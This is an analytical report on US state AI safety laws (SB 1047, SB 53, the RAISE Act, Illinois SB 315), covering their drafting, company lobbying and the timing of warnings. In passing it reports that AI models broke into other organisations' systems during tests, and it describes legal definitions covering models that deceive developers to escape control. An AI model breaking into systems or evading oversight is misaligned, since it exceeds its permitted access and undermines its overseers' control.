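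Such an experiment cannot test whether warnings about advanced AI take legislators' time away from other issues. A person can easily hold two concerns at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on frontier models cannot use that time for anything else. Reading a few headlines also only weakly imitates several years of news coverage, and concerns that people express in a survey may not affect how they vote.

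*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if this slowed AI down. The second figure is stronger evidence of support because the question included a drawback. Neither figure shows whether warnings affected public opinion, since a single poll measures support at only one moment, and people might want safety standards for AI for the same reasons they want them for cars or medicines.

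Kalkar and colleagues also cite a 2025 Fathom poll in which 67% of people had a positive impression of independent verification organisations (expert bodies that would check AI systems) and 70% called them an important first step. Fathom has a stake in the results because it is the source of a bill to create such organisations, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written for California senators.

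The earlier research that Jacobson and colleagues review is mixed on party differences. A 2019 survey found no significant link between party and the view that governing AI is important, but later polling found a growing divide. Almost everyone can support "guardrails" and still disagree about specific laws.

### The summer before September 2026

A dramatic warning and a burst of state lawmaking came within days of each other in September 2026. If the dates are right, the month is a useful test of timing.

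The public had heard a good deal about dangerous AI by then. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) summarises the summer's events. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out its next model, Astra, reaching the "Critical" danger level in its own safety framework.

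OpenAI's position on state law changed over the same weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked for amendments to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor their models for this kind of break-in, including during training. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, the bill on chatbots and children.

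### From 3 to 9 September

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it in Congress the next day, according to Malone.News. Congress has not passed the bill, so it could not have changed any state's law.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He called for companies to coordinate more and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc,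 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Reports give two dates for the resignation. Nairametrics, a Nigerian outlet, gives 9 September, while Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, gives Tuesday, which was the 8th. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Stanciuc's article appeared at 7:33 a.m. UTC on the 9th, when it was 12:33 a.m. in California.

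On 9 September OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026). The title uses Kingdon's term "policy window". Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not mention Coxon, but he cited a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution".

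### What became of the four bills

All four bills became law. Two of them concern outside auditors, who check whether AI companies do what they should. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits that state law requires (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, takes its name from one of the deaths that led to the chatbot laws (Forlini, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026). AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow a federal framework for screening orders, so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

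| Bill | Introduced | Last vote in the legislature | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (auditor designation) | 21 February 2025 | 30 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1405 (auditor register) | 21 February 2025 | by 31 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| SB 1119 (chatbots and children) | 17 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| AB 1864 (DNA synthesis) | 11 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 30 September 2026 |

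The introduction dates come from FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026), *SB 1119* (2026) and *AB 1864* (2026), and from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The details of the final votes and signatures come from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1864* (2026), CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) and the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, so AB 1405 must have passed by then.

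Every vote on these bills therefore took place at least eight days before Coxon resigned. Only Newsom's signature came afterward, and OpenAI endorsed the two audit bills the day he signed them. Sanders and Casar's announcement also came too late to affect any of the votes.

Coxon may have had more chance to influence Newsom's decision on AB 1864 than on SB 813. Newsom could have vetoed the bills, as he had SB 1047, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit bills because it thought they would add to regulatory fragmentation. But SB 813 had passed its last Senate vote 37–0, and it put into law a recommendation of Newsom's own expert panel. It reached his desk at 4 p.m. on 8 September and he signed it the next day, so he had probably already decided. AB 1864, the bill most closely related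 to the catastrophes that people like Coxon fear, stayed on his desk for nearly five weeks, until the last day he could act on it.

The bills also do not closely match the warning. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, but none of the four laws slows research. AB 1864 does not mention AI, although Lehane presented it as a safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats. In April 2025, the Assembly committee considering AB 1405 gave an everyday reason for the bill, saying that more and more organisations use AI and people want some assurance that it is safe.

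Earlier events are a more likely explanation. The Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and by the end of August there were no votes against it. The July break-ins might have changed some minds, but so might the amendments. The January version would have created a new state AI commission, while the final version gives the work to an existing agency. The vote totals don't show which of these explains the change.

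Other states had also taken up the idea of outside checks on AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues list an April 2026 Virginia law to study organisations that do such checks, a Connecticut pilot programme that passed in May, and an Illinois audit requirement from July. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was available and popular well before September.

### What the warning did afterwards

Coxon's warning may still have changed how politicians talked about the laws. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said on the day of the signing that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems pose real threats to humanity. He did not name Coxon and may have had something else in mind. But he had introduced the bill 18 months earlier, so whatever he learned that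 week was a new argument for it and cannot have been the reason he wrote it. Anyone who read only the press release could easily think it was the reason.

Malone.News argues that the Sanders bill, the resignation and the statements from AI companies were partly coordinated, and that Coxon created an opportunity to advance proposals that already existed. It points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that Coxon and Hubinger had arranged to speak out together. This is good evidence that the two of them planned their publicity, but not that they planned anything with Sanders. The newsletter also finds the bill's timing suspicious, saying it came five days before the incident its sponsors cite to justify it. But it reports that the sponsors cite OpenAI's July incident, which happened well before the bill.

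The claim about an opening is more plausible in Washington. According to the same newsletter, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked Barack Obama about the resignation at a fundraiser on 10 September, and Obama urged him to prepare a framework for AI. This is agenda-setting in Kingdon's sense, at least among Democrats, though it concerns federal law.

California's clearest response came on 18 September, when Newsom signed an executive order on AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order brought forward some of the deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year. The order also convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws, and raised the possibility of placing independent assessors inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. These ideas go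 well beyond the two laws Newsom had signed nine days earlier. Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down by then, so the order could be a response to him, Coxon, the July break-ins, or all of them.

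## How four frontier safety bills were written and changed

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and all three descend from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. These four bills are the fairest test of Sacks's charge against Anthropic because they address the dangers the company warns about. Dated letters, drafts and committee papers from legislators, companies and campaigners make it possible to check who proposed each bill, who asked for changes, and when Anthropic got involved.

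### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Nine months earlier, the Center had organised perhaps the best-known AI safety warning, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In this case, the warning and the bill were therefore closely connected through a campaign group.

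The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Its main provisions required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis of the later SB 53 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new state body would oversee them.

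On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer for large sums if its precautions fell short of an official standard, even when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write that standard. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

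Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be truthful about it, but could decide what it contained. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share legal liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic said it has a duty to try.

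The company also asked legislators to drop the new agency, the rules on pricing computing power, and the identity checks for cloud customers. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and no whistleblower rules for contractors. It warned that the agency might harm "the startup ecosystem", a phrase Sacks used 15 months later in his accusation against Anthropic.

In August the committee adopted many of these changes. It dropped the planned agency, gave some of its powers to an existing one, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The cloud rules, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower section stayed. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain. The letter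 was both lobbying and a safety warning, since Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

Most other large developers were less supportive. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern and that OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill, but Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, campaigned against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted evidence-based rules that could keep up with the technology.

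Anthropic did not start SB 1047. It sent its letter to the committee more than five months after Wiener introduced the bill, and nearly all the changes it requested made the bill less strict. A sceptic could reply that a company seeking regulatory capture would do the same, cutting the bill back until it required only what the company already did. That explanation fits the safety plan requirement, since Anthropic already had a plan. It fits poorly with the liability clause, which could have exposed Anthropic to enormous claims after a catastrophe.

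### What came back in SB 53

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with a much narrower bill. The version that the Senate passed in May protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener added the duties to publish and report in July, after the experts Newsom had convened finished their report. The Senate's unanimous vote in May therefore came before the bill contained the provisions that critics dislike, and senators divided on the finished bill in September.

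Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the expert group with two others. The group recommended incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more openness about risks.

SB 53's sponsors based their case on this report and on the developers' own statements. In a letter reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee, they pointed out that large developers "themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks". These warnings helped the sponsors argue that the bill only asked companies to act on what they had already said.

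The committee lists nearly 50 supporters, none of them a frontier developer, although the committee checked the list on 9 September, the day after Anthropic's endorsement. The list includes a few small AI companies, such as Elicit, which makes research software.

Legislators had rewritten the bill on 5 September. According to Wiener's office, an earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The late amendments also added the $500 million revenue threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. Anthropic endorsed it three days after the rewrite.

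Much of SB 53 as enacted resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. No new agency sets standards, each company writes its own safety plan, and developers have 15 days to report an incident. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's yearly audits and its fines tied to a model's computing cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic's letters may have contributed to these changes, but so may Newsom's experts and the business groups that opposed SB 53. The law has nothing like the liability clause at the core of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which is evidence that the company did not dictate the terms. Sponsors of frontier bills in several states had by then moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

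In its endorsement, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also wanted the bill to require more detail about safety tests and to let regulators update the rules. It worried that the computation threshold might not cover some powerful models.

Andreessen Horowitz was unhappy even with the narrower law. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said after the signing that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing out startups. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the firm, makes a constitutional argument about state bills in general. It says that some would impose significant costs on developers in other states, often with unclear benefits for the state that passes them.

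### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Encode campaigned for it, as it did for SB 53. When the legislature passed the bill in June, Gounardes openly relied on warnings about AI risks, saying that the people who know AI best consider these risks very likely.

That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. CCIA, a technology trade association, pointed out differences from California, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

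Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote on X that month that the company had not taken a position on the bill. He thought it was too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Four months later, Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging startups.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders before signing it. She then signs the bill as passed, and the legislature takes up the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in a separate bill, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act under such an agreement on 19 December 2025. The amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

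The amendment brought New York's bill close to California's. It removed the ban on risky releases and added a $500 million revenue threshold. It also lowered the maximum fine for a repeat violation to $3 million, still above California's limit of $1 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. New York also gave regulators the power to write detailed rules, which Anthropic had asked for when it endorsed SB 53 but California had not done.

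New York's bill also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Accounts differ on whether the state requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York requires a single audit, but Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires one.

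Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Hochul signed it. Any influence Anthropic had on its text was probably indirect, because Hochul modeled her changes on SB 53, which Anthropic had helped to shape. Bores had written a bill stricter than Anthropic could accept in June. His later run for Congress drew heavy spending from opponents in the AI industry.

### Rival bills in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic first backed different bills. On 4 February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a report on its model, and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have applied even if the model had helped someone kill 100 people with a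 biological weapon.

In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which required a published plan for public safety and child protection and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Under SB 3444, a victim would have had to prove intent or recklessness, which she thought would be very hard.

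In April, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This explanation is hard to accept in full because the shield was the main point of the bill.

Illinois's law came from a different bill, SB 315, whose existing contents the Senate replaced. Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced the new text on 13 May, and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored it in the House. Didech had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which included third-party audits of large frontier developers. Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, helped shape the new text. The Senate passed it 52–5, and the House passed it unanimously.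 Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, less than eight weeks after the announcement, whereas SB 53 had taken nearly nine months.

Supporters used companies' warnings more here than in the other states. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers had said their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Didech alluded to Mythos, a model Anthropic had said was too powerful to release to the public. He also argued that the harms were no longer theoretical, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a city's water utility.

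Another reason the companies supported SB 315 was that they wanted states to have consistent laws. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois committee in April that matching laws in three states could set a national direction. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

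Anthropic was the first AI company to support SB 315, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Anthropic also requested changes, as did Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI Project. The amendments they requested delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028, specified who may carry out an audit, and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. They also clarified that the act gives private citizens no new right to sue. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change.

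OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it because the audits had no established methods or certified auditors. Google and Meta belong to both NetChoice and CCIA.

### What the three laws require

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares them with SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. All five use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

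| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further size test | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue | $100 million computing cost | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
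| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, repeat violation | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, ten times the $1 million limit in each of the three laws. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue line.

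The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* illustrates the common design. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

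A large frontier developer, meaning one above both the computation and revenue thresholds, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The framework must also cover models used only internally. The law lists these subjects but lets the company decide how to address them. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

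The incident reporting requirements are narrow. In Illinois, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so they probably would not have met these definitions unless they involved deception. California and Illinois both require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

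Whistleblower protection in Illinois covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

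The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company and must see the unredacted documents. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Wisor told Dougherty that a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act applies from January 2027, but companies don't have to have a framework or an audit until a year later.

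### What a developer below the revenue line still owes

A startup with $40 million in annual revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. In Illinois, it would have to publish a short report when it releases the model, giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A model card, the technical description that developers often publish anyway, is enough if it contains this information.

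The startup must also report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and tell employees about them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. It does not need a safety framework, an audit, summaries of its risk assessments or an anonymous reporting channel. The Illinois provision on fines of $1 million and $3 million names only large frontier developers, and California also limits its fines to them. A small developer that forgets its report therefore breaks the law but does not face these fines.

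SB 53's sponsors wrote that the bill would "impose no burden on smaller companies". That is slightly too strong, because the bill does place a light burden on them, though few startups will ever face it. The sponsors estimated that companies training models at the scale the bill covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A startup that can spend that much has usually raised a lot of venture capital before earning much revenue.

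Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, told Illinois reporters that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The audit duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, so nearly all the companies he was describing would be exempt. He had a better argument about startups that adapt somebody else's large model. The Illinois definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in later modifications, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a small company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning such a model. The text could be clearer, because its definition of a developer suggests otherwise by requiring the company itself to train a model with the threshold amount of computing power.

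Kudon also argued that the $500 million threshold will exclude fewer companies as AI businesses grow. None of the provisions discussed here raises the threshold automatically. Whether it protects startups from a cost disadvantage depends on costs as well as on which companies have duties under the law.

### Anthropic's part in each bill

The dates do not support the claim that Anthropic started any of these bills.

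| Bill | Became public | Anthropic's position | Its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | July 2024: support only if amended. August 2024: benefits likely greater than costs | Shaped it, mostly by removing duties |
| SB 53 | January 2025, main duties added in July | September 2025: endorsed | Proposed an early version of the revenue line, by Amodei's account, then endorsed |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025: no position, with criticism. December 2025: welcomed the signed law | Welcomed it after changes |
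| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | May 2026: supported, and asked for amendments | Helped to shape it, then endorsed |

These are public positions, and a company can talk to a legislator long before it writes a letter. Illinois General Assembly records do not show who first suggested a bill's text. Anthropic's preferred Illinois bill, SB 3261, closely resembled Didech's, so the company may have been involved in Illinois earlier than its statements suggest, which could make it an important author of the 2026 law. That would still not support Sacks's accusation, because he made it in October 2025, when SB 53 was the only one of the four bills that a governor had signed.

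OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, spoke well of SB 53 only after it passed, and supported SB 315 before the final vote. Engine, the startup group, sees this change as a sign of how widely the state laws now affect the industry. By 2026, a developer that already had to obey California's law had little to lose from a similar one in Illinois and could benefit if that law discouraged other states from writing different rules.

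### Starting a bill and keeping its contents

Advocates were good at getting bills introduced. They had willing legislators, and they could quote safety warnings as evidence, often from the companies they wanted to regulate. The same few nonprofits were involved in several of the bills: Encode in California and New York, Economic Security California Action in both California bills, and Secure AI Project in California and Illinois.

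Several of the bills' major provisions did not become law. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, required shutdown mechanisms and audits, and clarified when developers were liable for catastrophes. SB 53, which California later enacted, included none of these measures. New York's legislature passed a ban on risky releases, but Governor Hochul had it removed. Most of what survived was close to what the largest developers already did voluntarily, as both Anthropic and SB 53's sponsors said at the time.

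Audits are the exception. They failed in SB 1047 and SB 53, were removed from the RAISE Act, and then passed in Illinois over the objections of several trade groups. One important difference was that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Four bills are too few to show that the companies' support was decisive, and Illinois had other advantages, such as two existing laws to copy and bipartisan support. Still, no demanding provision in these four bills became law over the united opposition of the frontier developers.

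Governors shaped these bills at least as much as companies did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and chose the experts whose report formed the basis of SB 53, and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act before she would sign it. A Utah bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*.

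## Lobbying and election spending on both sides

Political scientists' studies of how often lobbying changes policy suggest that most lobbyists fail. Sacks's charge against Anthropic depends on the assumption that one company can get laws passed by campaigning for them.

### How often lobbying works

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues chosen at random from those that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. The random selection was meant to avoid a bias in accounts of lobbying, which tend to start from famous successes and so make lobbyists look more powerful than they are. The researchers picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials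 to find out who was on each side, and then followed every issue for about four years.

Policy had not changed at all by the end on six out of ten issues. When it did change, the change was significant more than twice as often as modest. A typical issue had two sides, one that wanted something new and one that defended the existing policy. Defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success.

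Money was a poor predictor of which side won. On the 64 issues the researchers could compare, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Baumgartner and colleagues think one reason is competition, since when one side starts to spend heavily, the other usually finds money and allies too. Another is that rich and poor groups often work together. For example, telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills and recruited consumer groups and Mexican American organisations to join it. A coalition member explained that "you have to put a human face on this", but the campaign failed.

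Everyone on the same side of a bill or election gets the same result, so it is hard to measure how much any one member contributed. Anthropic, for example, was one of many supporters of SB 53.

The study does not show that money is useless. Existing policy may already favour whoever lobbied successfully in earlier decades, and a rich group may keep an issue from coming up. The study also covers only the federal government and predates the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which allowed independent groups to spend unlimited sums on elections.

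### What a donation buys

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who meets donors and votes their way may not be doing it for the money. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment in the summer of 2013. A liberal campaign group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. In each group, the email to one randomly chosen office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other two called them "local constituents".

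Congressional offices were about equally likely to offer some kind of meeting whether a group was described as donors or as constituents. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups described as donors (about eight offices out of 64) and only 2.4% of those described as constituents (about three out of 127). These numbers are small, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

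The emails did not say that the visitors had given to that particular politician, so a reputation for giving seems to be enough. But the experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

Companies might also gain influence by giving officials technical information that nobody else has. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared types of commenter. Businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little sign that companies capture regulators through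 written comments alone, but they did not study private meetings.

### Bills that travel between states

Lobbyists can offer state legislators finished bills, which are more useful than donations. Reporters from USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity spent two years measuring this practice. USA TODAY and the Republic used software to compare nearly a million state and federal bills with "model bills" written by companies, industry groups and think tanks. Over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

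That is a success rate of about 21%, compared with MultiState's average of under 15% for state bills in general. The copied bills may do better because they are already well drafted and have a lobbyist supporting them. But their writers can also choose which states to try, and probably start with friendly ones. The software looked for matching text, so it missed bills that borrowed an idea and reworded it.

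Many legislators did not know that the bills they sponsored were copied from model legislation. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of such bills, and about half said they knew. One Pennsylvania representative was stunned to hear that he had put his name to 72 of them.

Legislators copy outside drafts more often when they have little time and few staff. California and New York, which passed the first two frontier safety laws, have full-time legislatures with large staffs, so they are unlikely to pass an outside draft without reading it. A company that wanted to spread a template bill would do better in smaller capitols, and the most suspicious case in AI involved several of them.

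### Google and the chatbot bills of 2026

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described six chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All resembled a bill that Oregon had just passed but differed from it in three ways, each of which favored chatbot companies.

Five of the six bills exempted a chatbot that is part of another service. A company whose only product is a companion app would have to obey the law, while Meta or Google might not have to for a chatbot inside a larger product. The bills also limited lawsuits by users, and the strictest limit left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. They also narrowed when a company has to treat a user as a child. Arizona's version applied its rules for children only to account holders who are minors, so the rules would not cover a child who used the chatbot without an account.

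Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". He also defended the narrow rules on age, arguing that a company can be sure a user is a child only by collecting private information.

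This is good evidence that Google helped shape some of the bills, but weaker evidence that it drafted all six. Legislators copy from each other without help from companies, and the Colorado bill's sponsor, Sean Camacho, told The Colorado Sun that he had used parts of other states' laws. At that point, no organisation had registered to lobby against his bill. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that the chatbot laws of 12 states were more alike than different, but most of those laws build on the ones that New York and California passed in 2025.

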